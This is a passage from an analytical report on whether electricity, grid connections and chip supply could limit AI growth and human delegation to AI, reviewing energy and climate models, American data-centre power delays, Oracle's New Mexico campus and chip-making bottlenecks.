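For energy, the paper uses an archetype called "shifting the burden", in which a quick remedy relieves a symptom and so weakens the incentive to treat the cause. AI companies respond to a power shortage by securing more power. Microsoft, for example, signed a $10 billion deal for 10.5 GW of renewable capacity. The new supply relieves the shortage but makes companies dependent on ever more energy and distracts them from "frugal AI", the paper's preferred solution, which would use less energy.

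The paper quotes an estimate in which training compute grows much faster than efficiency. A training run in 2030 might use 5,000 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 and which needed about 27 MW to train. Better hardware would cut the power needed to a quarter, and a more compact number format would halve it again. Training for three times as long would bring the total reduction to 24-fold, though the longer run would not save any energy. The 2030 run would still need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1 405B did, or more than 5 GW.

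Whether new power plants merely shift the burden depends on which problem they are meant to solve. Someone worried about emissions has reason to prefer frugal AI to new plants. But the two remedies affect delegation in the same way, because greater efficiency has the same effect as extra supply. Frugal AI would keep people from handing over more decisions only if they also chose to use AI less. The paper also raises this more radical option, asking what level of AI would be good enough.

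They also warn of "overshoot and collapse", in which growth lowers its own limit, as when a fishing fleet catches so many fish that too few remain to breed. They say AI-generated text could spoil the data used to train later models, and data centres could damage the climate, water supplies and ecosystems that everyone depends on.

Electricity doesn't fit this pattern well, because heavy demand usually leads to a bigger grid, as in DNV's grid expansion loop, whereas heavy fishing shrinks the stock of fish. Climate damage might eventually reduce power supplies, for instance if droughts leave power plants without cooling water, but this would take much longer than building new plants. The warning is more convincing about environmental harm than about a collapse in AI use.

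The paper's judgement that "capital is not yet scarce" held up in the following year. The IEA puts capital expenditure by five large technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025, with a further rise of 75 per cent expected in 2026. The paper also included an estimate that some of the largest companies needed about $600 billion of annual revenue to break even on their data centres and were about $500 billion short. But its main diagram shows investment only as strengthening growth, and leaves out the possibility that disappointed investors could slow it.

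### Planetary energy ceilings

The most distant limits appear in work by Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. They ask how long energy demand can grow exponentially before it meets a physical ceiling. If demand starts at $D_0$ and grows at a continuous rate $r$, it reaches a ceiling $S$ when $D_0 e^{rt} = S$, which gives

$$t = \frac{k}{r}, \qquad k = \ln\frac{S}{D_0}$$

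The ceiling for solar energy on Earth is all the sunlight that reaches the planet, about 5.5 million exajoules (EJ) a year. That is about 8,600 times the 633 EJ the world now uses each year. Demand would reach the ceiling in about 300 years if it grew 3 per cent a year, and in about 60 years if it grew 15 per cent a year.

Because the time it takes to reach a ceiling depends on the ceiling's logarithm, raising the ceiling adds little time. At 15 per cent annual growth, doubling the available sunlight would add less than five years. Energy use would reach the entire output of the sun, about two billion times what reaches the Earth, in only 204 years. Waste heat would become a problem at a similar point to the solar ceiling. If the energy came from fusion or fossil fuels instead of sunlight, it would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water after 67 years, according to the paper.

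This arithmetic is right, but it applies 15 per cent growth to all 633 EJ, when that is roughly the recent growth rate of data centres' electricity use. Data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025, according to IEA figures quoted in Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence in En-ROADS*, which is about 1.7 EJ, or less than 0.3 per cent of the total. If data centres grow at 15 per cent and everything else at 2 per cent, total energy use grows at about 2.04 per cent. Electricity use followed a similar pattern in 2025, when data centres' demand grew by 17 per cent but total demand grew by only 3 per cent, according to the IEA.

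Treating the two kinds of demand separately moves the solar ceiling from 60 years away to about 100. Nachtrieb and Smith do separate them in their simulation, in which solar panels cover the Earth's land and sea around 2100, about 75 years from now. Their starting figure for AI, 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, is also too high. It is the usual estimate for all data centres, and Climate Interactive attributes only about a third of data centres' use to AI-focused ones.

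Either way, the growth rate would have to hold for several generations. After about 39 years at 15 per cent a year, data centres alone would use as much energy as the whole world does today. Long before then, they would have to outbid homes, factories and transport for much of their energy. Nachtrieb and Smith say that higher electricity prices, better efficiency and a shortage of training data could slow AI earlier, but they treat its growth rate as a fixed input.

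The solar ceiling is about three million times data centres' present electricity use. People would almost certainly run out of tasks to delegate before AI came near it, so a three-year delay in opening a substation limits delegation much more.

### AI in global climate and energy models

World3, the simulation behind *The Limits to Growth*, links population, industry, food, resources and pollution. Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025) added AI to its 2004 version in *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*. They tried to build a separate AI sector, but it needed too much data, so they added AI only as a source of pollution. The model allocates a share of industrial output to AI and converts that share into carbon emissions and electronic waste.

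Long-lived pollution peaks later and 4 per cent higher than in the standard run. By 2100 it is 45 per cent higher, mostly because pollution in the standard run has had longer to decline. The authors call the work a proof of concept and say that any of their coefficients could be wrong by a factor of ten. The model tests only how AI affects the planet's limits. Those limits can slow AI only by shrinking industry as a whole, so the model cannot show AI running short of power in a healthy economy.

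A more developed model comes from John Sterman, a system dynamics professor at MIT, and Jennifer Turliuk. Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, set out a framework for weighing AI's emissions against the cuts it might make possible. Sterman and colleagues built this framework into En-ROADS, a public climate simulator, and Climate Interactive's *New in En‑ROADS* (2026) announced the feature in July. The simulator calculates data centres' electricity use as

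$$\text{population} \times \frac{\text{GDP}}{\text{person}} \times \frac{\text{compute}}{\text{GDP}} \times \frac{\text{energy}}{\text{compute}}$$

In the baseline, electricity use rises from about 810 TWh in 2026 to nearly 6,500 TWh in 2100. The starting figure is well above the IEA's 485 TWh for 2025, even allowing for a year of fast growth. Compute per unit of GDP grows quickly and then levels off because the remaining sectors have less use for it, not because of electricity constraints.

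The sector has three reinforcing loops: experience makes AI more useful, experience makes it cheaper, and AI can raise economic output. Its two balancing loops are the cost of infrastructure and the energy each computation needs. Unlike the balancing loop in the limits-to-growth pattern, these two weaken as growth continues, because costs and energy use per computation fall as companies gain experience. For example, if users set energy per computation to fall by 20 per cent with each doubling of capacity, a doubling would raise energy use by 60 per cent once all data centres had reached the new standard.

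Sterman and Turliuk are mainly concerned with AI's effect on the wider economy. Walsh, in *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?*, reports that data centres' own emissions add about a tenth of a degree to warming by 2100. If AI eventually raised world output by 25 per cent, warming would increase from 3.3°C to 3.6°C. Some of this extra warming would come from people spending money that AI had saved them, so it depends on how much they delegate to AI as well as how much electricity their AI uses. The baseline sets this economic effect to zero because estimates of it differ so much.

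En-ROADS is a global model, so it doesn't represent overloaded regional grids. Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence (AI) FAQs* advises users who want to simulate restricted AI growth to weaken the links that drive demand and to slow the fall in costs. This produces a lower curve, but the user chooses the strength of the constraint in advance.

Higher prices could limit AI's electricity use in models like these, and Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) tested by how much in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*. They added AI computing to the Global Change Analysis Model, which balances supply and demand across the energy system, and ran it for the United States. In their baseline, AI data centres use about 830 TWh in 2050, roughly a tenth of the country's electricity. Varying the price elasticity of demand (the percentage change in demand for each 1 per cent change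 in price) from −0.2 to −1.2 changed electricity use by no more than 5 per cent. Making demand respond more strongly to rising incomes increased electricity use by about 150 per cent by mid-century.

Kim and colleagues conclude that price has limited power to restrain AI, but this may be because the price hardly moved in their model. With a constant elasticity, a 5 per cent change in demand across that range implies that the price of AI computing shifted by only about 10 per cent. At their middle elasticity of −0.7, a doubling of the price would cut demand by 38 per cent. Such a jump would be most likely where local grids are constrained, which they left for future work.

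### What happens to delegation

None of these models has a variable for the tasks or decisions that people hand over to AI. The nearest substitute and what it leaves out both differ between models.

| Model | Nearest variable to delegation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Özgün and colleagues | Demand for AI computing | Whether a power shortage means fewer delegated decisions or only fewer generated videos |
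| *Limits to AI Growth* | Size of AI models and their infrastructure | Delegation that keeps growing on existing chips after scaling stops |
| Nachtrieb and Smith | Energy demand | Getting more work out of each unit of energy |
| Guliyeva and colleagues | Share of industrial output spent on AI | Everything AI does except pollute |
| Sterman and Turliuk, in En-ROADS | Compute per unit of GDP | Whether AI helps people to decide or decides for them |
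| Kim and colleagues | Number of calculations | Differences in how much each task is worth |

The omission matters most if delegation changes the people who do it. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi's model of skill and reliance, tracks delegation closely but leaves out physical limits. In the model, people who delegate more practise less and lose skill, which makes AI look better by comparison, so they delegate still more. The model has two stable states, delegating everything and delegating nothing, with a threshold between them.

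With the paper's default settings, a person exactly as skilled as the AI has a delegation threshold of one third. Someone who delegates 40 per cent of their tasks goes on to delegate all of them and loses the skill entirely, while someone who delegates 30 per cent gradually stops delegating. A temporary shortage that moved people from 40 to 30 per cent could therefore change the outcome permanently, even if computing power later caught up completely, whereas an energy model would show only a one-off delay.

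This result comes from an uncalibrated model, and rationing might reduce how much people delegate without changing how much they want to. It also depends on what the shortage restricts. If inference were scarce while training continued, AI would keep improving. In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, raising the AI's skill from 0.5 to 0.8, on a scale where 1 is perfect, lowers the same person's threshold from 33 per cent to below 12 per cent. Someone whom the shortage had held at 30 per cent would then still end up delegating everything, unless the extra practice had raised their own skill enough to compensate.

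## Is there enough electricity?

Most delays arise in getting power to the particular site where a data centre needs it, whereas global energy models treat grid power as one large quantity. The evidence is mainly American because almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

### Before the power comes on

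A developer starts by asking the local utility for a connection. The grid operator then studies how the new site would change power flows and which lines and substations would need upgrades. The magazine Works in Progress argues that this step is the main bottleneck and that the country is short of connections rather than energy. New power plants wait for similar studies, and their median wait rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months by 2023. Operators take requests in order of arrival, so a valuable project can wait behind a less important one.

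The site also needs equipment, which can take years to arrive. *The Great Power Up*, a guide from the law firm Foley & Lardner, gives lead times of one to three years for gas engines and large transformers, and two to four years for large gas turbines. *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, gives 18 to 24 months from order to operation for small gas turbines, and 36 to 48 months for large combined-cycle plants, which burn less fuel because they reuse their exhaust heat.

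Data centers themselves are quicker to build. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, gives a typical construction time of 12 to 18 months, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that even the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

| Step | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Constructing the data centre | 12–18 months | Patrizio |
| Connecting a new power plant to the grid | 55 months (median, 2023) | Works in Progress |
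| Obtaining a large transformer | 1–3 years | Foley & Lardner |
| Small gas turbine, order to operation | 18–24 months | Epoch AI |
| Combined-cycle gas plant, order to operation | 36–48 months | Epoch AI |
| Air permits, pipeline routes, local consent | No standard time | |

Developers can work on these steps at the same time, so the slowest one sets the opening date. If a company ordered everything on the same day and relied on a new combined-cycle plant, its building would be finished at least 18 months before it had power. Ma, who writes about Chinese technology, relays an interview in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said it was now more accurate to say "we're short on power" than short of chips, since chips sit idle without a powered building.

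### How much power is missing?

The most careful estimate of demand is in the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre. It calculates electricity use from the number of servers and AI chips that manufacturers have shipped or expect to ship. American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 per cent of the country's electricity. The central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8 per cent, with a range from 9.5 to 15.3 per cent. Reaching 649 TWh would take growth of about 22 per cent a year. The forecast deliberately leaves out limits on grid power, so it shows how much electricity the chips would use if they could all be switched on.

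EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, worked from construction plans instead of chip shipments and reached a similar range of 9 to 17 per cent for 2030. Estimates of current use agree less. The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* attributes the 7 per cent in its title to the International Energy Agency. Data centres would have had to increase their use by about half in one year to reach 7 per cent from Berkeley's 4.7 per cent in 2024, so the agency and Berkeley are probably counting differently.

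Forecasts look much more alarming in gigawatts than in terawatt-hours. S&P Global expects data centres to need 183 GW from the grid in 2030, up from the 117 GW it forecast a year earlier. Berkeley's 649 TWh, spread evenly over the year, is only 74 GW. The figures differ partly because gigawatts usually describe the most a site might draw, while terawatt-hours measure what it uses. Servers are often partly idle, but grid planners still have to prepare for peak demand.

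Planned capacity is larger still. 刘 (2026), in *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, cites the website Data Center Map, which lists 49.2 GW of American data centres in operation, 69.6 GW under construction and 276.3 GW planned. Many of the planned sites will open late or never, so the Berkeley forecast, which is based on chips, is a better guide to demand than developers' announcements.

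Currence, a firm that sells energy data, tracks 777 large projects. According to Patrizio, it expects 30 to 50 per cent of the capacity due in 2026 to be late. But by its own figures, only about 5 GW of the 16 GW due this year was under construction in July, and a site where building hasn't started by then is unlikely to open by December. That would make 69 per cent late, unless some builders had made progress that Currence couldn't see. In 2025, more than a quarter of expected capacity missed its date, and developers quietly postponed another tenth of projects.

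Insurance brokers have produced some of the most quoted figures. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, reports that an executive at Marsh expects 50 to 60 per cent of projects to overrun the one to two years developers are counting on. Howden, another broker, calculates that power to data centres has grown 19 per cent a year since 2000 while grid capacity has grown 2 per cent. At that rate, the entire country's data centres would have drawn about a third of a gigawatt in 2000, which is implausibly little at the height of the dot-com boom. Howden also estimates that if data centres kept to their present 5 per cent of grid capacity, they would need up to 110 GW from outside the grid by 2030, but it considers that much off-grid power unlikely. Both firms sell insurance to projects like these, so they benefit when developers worry about delays.

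Morgan Stanley is the source of most of the shortfall figures in the press. Its figure of 77 GW covers 2026 to 2029 and counts only generating equipment that developers have already bought. *大摩：美国AI供电缺口或达77GW 有望催生2400亿美元市场* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that the 77 GW makes up most of a $240 billion market the bank foresees for makers of on-site power equipment, so for investors in those companies the shortfall means future sales. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026) gives the bank's estimate for 2028 as a gap of 32 GW, or 34 per cent of what developers need, after allowing for gas turbines and fuel cells they may still install.

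This smaller figure implies that developers want about 94 GW over three years, or 31 GW a year, so a 32 GW gap puts them roughly one year behind schedule by the end of 2028. The bank seems to expect less disruption than that. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects about 5 GW to slip into 2029 and considers the fall in AI shares excessive.

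### Why time matters more than price

At a conference in Berlin in October 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the cost of opening a data centre three months late at $10 billion. The estimate assumes a one-gigawatt site that costs perhaps $50 billion and earns $40 billion a year, according to *黄仁勋，算了一笔100亿美元的账* (中国证券报, China Securities Journal, 2026). Huang was promoting pre-assembled equipment that can cut installation from six months to as little as 14 days at a site that already has power. The same calculation applies to a site that is waiting for electricity.

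A quarter of a year has about 2,190 hours, so at full load the site would use

$$1{,}000\ \text{MW} \times 2{,}190\ \text{h} = 2.19\ \text{million MWh}$$

That electricity costs $131 million at $60 per MWh and $438 million at $200. The extra $307 million is about 3 per cent of the revenue Huang says the delay would cost.

Huang's figure overstates the loss, because revenue isn't profit and some of the work would only be postponed. A more cautious estimate counts only financing costs. At an assumed interest rate of 8 per cent, $50 billion in idle buildings and chips costs $1 billion a quarter, excluding the chips' loss of value. On that basis, waiting for electricity at $60 per MWh makes sense only if the alternative costs more than about $500 per MWh.

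Developers treat costly generators as a temporary source of power until they can connect to the grid, because the extra expense would eventually outweigh the gain from opening early. Paying $200 instead of $60 for power adds $1.2 billion a year, so a company that opened three months early and then stayed on expensive power would use up its $1 billion gain in about ten months.

High electricity prices therefore do little to restrain delegation. If the operator in this example passed on the full increase from $60 to $200, its customers would pay about 3 per cent more for AI, which would change very few decisions about whether to use AI or a person. A grid connection that arrives two years late is a bigger obstacle, because the site cannot operate in the meantime.

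### Ways round the grid

The grid still supplied most American data centres in June 2026, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) in *US Grid Constraints*, published by SemiAnalysis. But they think data centres could have more than 40 GW of their own generation by 2028. By September, the supply chain for equipment to generate power on site had 75 GW of binding orders, according to Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* The University of Houston notes that some utilities increasingly require large customers to bring their own power before connecting.

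**On-site gas** is the usual choice. Morgan Stanley estimates the market at $240 billion for 120 GW, or $2 billion per gigawatt, which is 4 per cent of the cost of Huang's data centre. Small turbines can cost over 50 per cent more than combined-cycle ones, but they arrive one to two years sooner. Some companies convert engines from retired aircraft, and Elon Musk's xAI has installed eight of these in Mississippi. An analyst at Rystad Energy, quoted by 刘, says a data centre using them can be running in two years, and that only speed matters, not cost or efficiency.

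**Fuel cells** turn gas into electricity without burning it, but they need the same pipelines as turbines, and their supply is also limited. 李's *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险”* cites Morgan Stanley's forecast that Bloom Energy, the main maker, will contribute about 6 GW between 2026 and 2028, compared with 19 GW from on-site turbines and engines. If SemiAnalysis is right about 40 GW, that 25 GW total is about 15 GW too low, and the bank's 32 GW gap shrinks by nearly half. Workers could be scarcer than machines. The same article cites an estimate by CSIS, a Washington think tank, that the current workforce can install only 10 to 20 GW of gas generation a year.

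**Flexible load** is the cheapest option. Utilities build grids for the hottest afternoons, so they have spare capacity most of the time. Epoch AI cites a study estimating that the existing American grid could take 76 GW of data centres if they cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25 per cent, spread over about 85 hours. At Huang's $40 billion per gigawatt a year, losing 0.25 per cent of the work would cost $100 million per gigawatt. This requires no new power plant, but the operator must promise to cut back when asked, as Google has done in Indiana and Tennessee. Epoch AI warns that the estimate may be too optimistic, since nobody has tried this at close to that scale. A proposal by the grid operator PJM to make such cuts compulsory if too few sites volunteered met strong opposition.

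**Off-grid solar** with batteries and some gas backup might take about two years to set up. Each gigawatt of panels needs about 30 square kilometres of land. Epoch AI knew of no gigawatt-scale data centre planning to rely mainly on solar.

**Moving elsewhere** can be quick if a region has spare power. Developers already favour Texas, Ohio and other American states with plentiful energy, and Gulf countries are offering their own energy to attract developers. Morgan Stanley has cut its forecast of the American share of the world's computing power from 60 to 55 per cent. But it expects slow permits in Europe and political risk in the Middle East to limit the shift abroad.

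A local power shortage would hold back new models more than it would restrict the use of existing ones. Epoch AI estimates that a single training run for one of the largest models could need 4 to 16 GW by 2030, ideally in one place. Delegated work runs on models that are already trained, and it can be spread across many smaller sites wherever there is power.

### Oracle's New Mexico site

Project Jupiter is a data center campus near Santa Teresa, on the Mexican border, where Oracle plans to run computers for OpenAI. Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026) puts the campus's planned power use at 2.45 GW and its cost at up to $165 billion. Oracle avoided the wait for turbines by choosing fuel cells. But the fuel cells need a gas pipeline almost 18 miles long, part of which would cross state land.

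New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused permission for the Project Jupiter pipeline in March 2026 and again in July. Her reasons were the small revenue the state would receive and the environmental risk to its land (D'Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*). The pipeline company, Energy Transfer, moved its completion date from August 2026 to February 2027. It has also asked federal regulators to approve the pipeline, but the state's attorney general calls their review "inadequate" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review*).

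In September, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which a company uses to claim relief from a contract because of events outside its control. *Oracle cites 'force majeure' on Project Jupiter seeking protection from loan debt* (Salas, 2026) links the notice to an $18 billion loan. According to 刘, Oracle will delay its payments if the campus doesn't open on time in 2028. A local delay can become a problem for lenders long before any customer notices it.

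That month the state's supreme court lifted a stay on the project's air-quality permit. But the permit's timetable was still in dispute at the end of October, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026). County commissioners also decided to notify the developers of a breach of their agreement with the county.

Oracle's fallback is to truck in compressed gas, as it has done for more than a year at a site near Salt Lake City. Trucked gas costs about four times as much as pipeline gas. If the fuel for one MWh normally costs $25 (an assumed figure), trucking would add $75, which is well worth paying on the earlier arithmetic. The main obstacle is volume, because the full campus would need roughly a thousand truckloads a day if the fuel cells convert half of the gas's energy into electricity and a trailer holds about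 400 gigajoules. Trucks could start up the first building but could not realistically run all four.

The pipeline's new date is still well before 2028, so the dispute may not delay any computing. But Oracle can't simply pay for the state's consent, the way it could pay to get around the turbine shortage and perhaps some of the gas shortage.

Sites that rely on the grid face similar problems. Oracle's 1.3 GW project in Wisconsin must wait for a new review of its transmission line. 李 reports that the site may not get full power until October 2028 at the earliest, or spring 2029 in a bad case.

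### China has power but fewer good chips

China connected 429 GW of new generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to figures in the Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar made up 83 per cent of it, and on average they produce far less than their full capacity. Epoch AI divides new solar capacity by five to estimate how many data centres it could support. Applying the same rule to both wind and solar in China gives about 71 GW, and coal and gas added another 54 GW. Together that could power well over 100 GW of data centres, more than twice what the United States has in operation, although homes and factories need much of that electricity.

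After touring China's AI centres in 2025, Ma wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that people there treated energy as a "solved problem". But Chinese chips do less computing per unit of electricity than American ones. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American site, according to Epoch AI. Under DNV's rule that the scarcer input sets the limit, more electricity would do little for China until it has better chips. The United States has the chips but lacks sites with the power to run them.

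### Will power bind for months or for years?

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* called electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. A later CSIS essay, *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, warns that the supply of power could cap American innovation. People who expect the constraint to last point to turbine backlogs, a shortage of skilled workers and the years it takes to build transmission lines.

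Epoch AI expects that securing power will add months, but not years, to data centre construction. It assumes that American AI will need 100 GW by 2030. By then, GE Vernova and Siemens, two of the three largest turbine makers, plan to build well over 200 GW of gas turbines together, and solar could support another 40 GW of data centres. Reducing electricity use when the grid is strained could free up tens of gigawatts more. Since chips cost about ten times as much as power in a leading data centre, AI companies can outbid most other buyers of electricity.

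Only part of the turbine total is likely to be available for AI in the United States. GE Vernova earns about 40 per cent of its revenue there and Siemens about 20 per cent. If those shares also applied to turbines, about 72 GW of the planned output would go to American buyers. Epoch AI counts only 80 per cent of gas capacity as reliable at peak times, which would leave about 57 GW for AI and all other uses. Mitsubishi Heavy, the third maker, would add some. Epoch AI's conclusion may still be right, but it depends on flexible load or on AI companies taking turbines that others have ordered.

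Events since that essay appeared in December 2025 support parts of both arguments. Many projects are late, but the power capacity of the largest single AI data centre has been doubling every ten months since mid-2024. The consensus has shifted more than once. In March 2026, in remarks that LongPort reposted, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said the main limit was moving back from power to chip manufacturing. By the autumn, Huang and Broadcom's chief executive were calling power harder to arrange than chips. Executives with disappointing sales also have reason to blame the grid. Latitude Media, an energy news company, accepts that power is a real bottleneck but warns that it could become "a comfortable scapegoat".

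A power shortage seems more likely to delay AI's growth than to stop it, because supply responds to demand. Grid capacity grows slowly, but manufacturers are expanding and developers have ordered a lot of on-site generation. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) finds that existing gas and coal plants would meet most of the extra demand in 2030, but that there would be time to build new capacity by 2035. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Forecasts 316 GW of Worldwide Data Center IT Capacity* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley still expects the world's data centre capacity to grow from 136 GW at the end of 2026 to 316 GW in 2030, which is about 23 per cent a year.

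The delay depends on how a developer gets its electricity. At Berkeley's forecast growth rate, demand rises by half during the two years it takes to install small turbines or converted engines. During a 55-month wait for a new plant to join the grid, it grows to two and a half times its starting level. If only the richest companies could use the faster options, smaller ones could fall behind permanently even while total capacity kept growing.

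More efficient chips reduce the effect of limits on power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 per cent a year. If power for AI grew by 22 per cent a year and all of it ran hardware that kept improving at that rate, computing would grow by about 71 per cent a year. If power grew by only 15 per cent a year, computing would still grow by 61 per cent, a lasting but mild slowdown.

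There is little sign so far that the shortage is discouraging the investment that would end it. Developers build for forecast demand, and the forecasts have kept rising. Local consent is less certain. In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Developers can pay more for turbines or gas, but higher bids from AI companies may raise neighbours' electricity bills and make their consent harder to get.

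## Are there enough chips?

Nearly all advanced AI chips come through a few suppliers. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design their own chips but pay other companies to make them. Buyers who can't get enough chips from these suppliers have no alternative comparable to the gas turbines that developers can install when grid power is short.

### Where supply can stick

Chip production starts in a factory called a fab, which prints circuits onto discs of silicon. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI processors. It needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. Most AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit.

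The times for lithography and fabs in this table are estimates by Epoch AI.

| Step | Main suppliers | Time to expand |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | 12–18 months from order to delivery |
| Fabrication in an upgraded fab | TSMC | About 2 years |
| Fabrication in a new fab | TSMC | 4–5 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Years if it takes a new fab |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | About a year to double |

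Upgrading an existing fab takes two years, most of it spent waiting for ASML's machines and the rest installing them and raising the share of chips that work. A new fab takes about three years to build, and permits and preparation can add one or two more. Packaging lines are quicker to set up. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts in October 2024 that the company had more than doubled its packaging capacity in a year and would probably double it again, but that this still wasn't enough.

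As in DNV's model, the scarcer input sets the limit inside a chip. TSMC could double its output of processors, but without memory to go with the extra processors, sales would hardly change. Memory seems to have been especially tight in early 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture*, memory prices rose sixfold in a year. Memory makers can move some production from phones and laptops to AI, which is faster than building a fab but leaves less memory for other buyers.

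Suppliers also have good reason to expand more slowly than their customers would like. A fab has to stay busy for many years to pay for itself, while an AI company can cut its orders within months. Epoch AI notes that chip makers and investors reacted with disbelief when Sam Altman of OpenAI tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024. If suppliers plan for much less growth than AI companies expect, a shortage can last even when customers would pay very high prices.

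### How fast compute is growing

Researchers usually measure the world's compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak computing speed of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This assumes that new chips take three months to install. If they take six, the figure is about 12 million.

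Epoch AI estimates that the compute in the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT had just set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. There are signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

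Much of this growth comes from better chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a JPMorgan forecast from June that AI chip shipments would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 (up 61 per cent) and 23.3 million in 2027 (up 43 per cent). For total compute to grow 2.5-fold in 2027, the average chip would have to be 75 per cent more powerful than in 2026. The mix of chips can change quickly. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments of Google's chips rose by about 65 per cent but their total compute doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

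Chips' peak calculation speed probably understates the growth that matters most for delegation. AI agents spend much of their time moving data in and out of memory, and newer chips have improved more at this than at calculation. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold.

Chip production at this pace would eventually run into the power limits described in the previous section. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 GW of power for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, the world's 16 million H100-equivalents needed about 18 GW. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year and energy efficiency improved by 40 per cent a year, the power needed would grow by 79 per cent a year. AI chips alone would then need about 325 GW by the end of 2030, slightly more than the 316 GW Morgan Stanley expects all the world's data centres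 to have. To avoid that shortfall, hardware would have to become efficient faster than it has so far, power supply would have to exceed that forecast, or chip sales would have to slow.

### Will longer waits slow the largest developers?

In an essay written when OpenAI had roughly $15 billion worth of compute, Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would slow simply because AI companies were getting bigger. A small company can rent chips almost at once. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, and building a data centre for hundreds of thousands takes one to two years. Compute worth $300 billion might need new fabs, which take four to five years to build. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

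On this argument, longer waits slow growth because investors want to see what one stage earns before they pay for one ten times as large. OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year in dollar terms. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer waits would delay that to around 2035.

The five-year delay depends heavily on a rough estimate. Later in the same essay, Epoch AI implies that each tenfold increase adds eight months to the wait rather than a year, and says it could add as little as four. The argument also assumes that investors will wait for results, and so far they mostly haven't. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027.

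The leading developers have not slowed much either. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, though some of the recent increase went to higher rents rather than more chips.

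They have kept growing partly by renting chips that already exist. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its rival xAI. The deal gave Anthropic much more compute without requiring a new fab.

### How long can developers take chips from others?

The leading developers could still take many more of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and the AI labs inside Google and Meta about 15 per cent. The five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. These estimates are tentative, especially for Google and Meta, which own about a third of the world's AI compute but don't publish how they divide it.

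The other half is already in use. Some of it is used to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram, and some runs image generators, smaller companies' language models or models that anyone can download. Anthropic or OpenAI can get it only by paying more than its current users do.

A developer whose compute grows faster than the world's takes a rising share of it, and the share cannot exceed 100 per cent. If a group of developers starts with share $s$, and its compute grows by a factor of $m$ a year while the world's grows by a factor of $w$, it runs out of room after

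$$t = \frac{\ln(1/s)}{\ln(m/w)}$$

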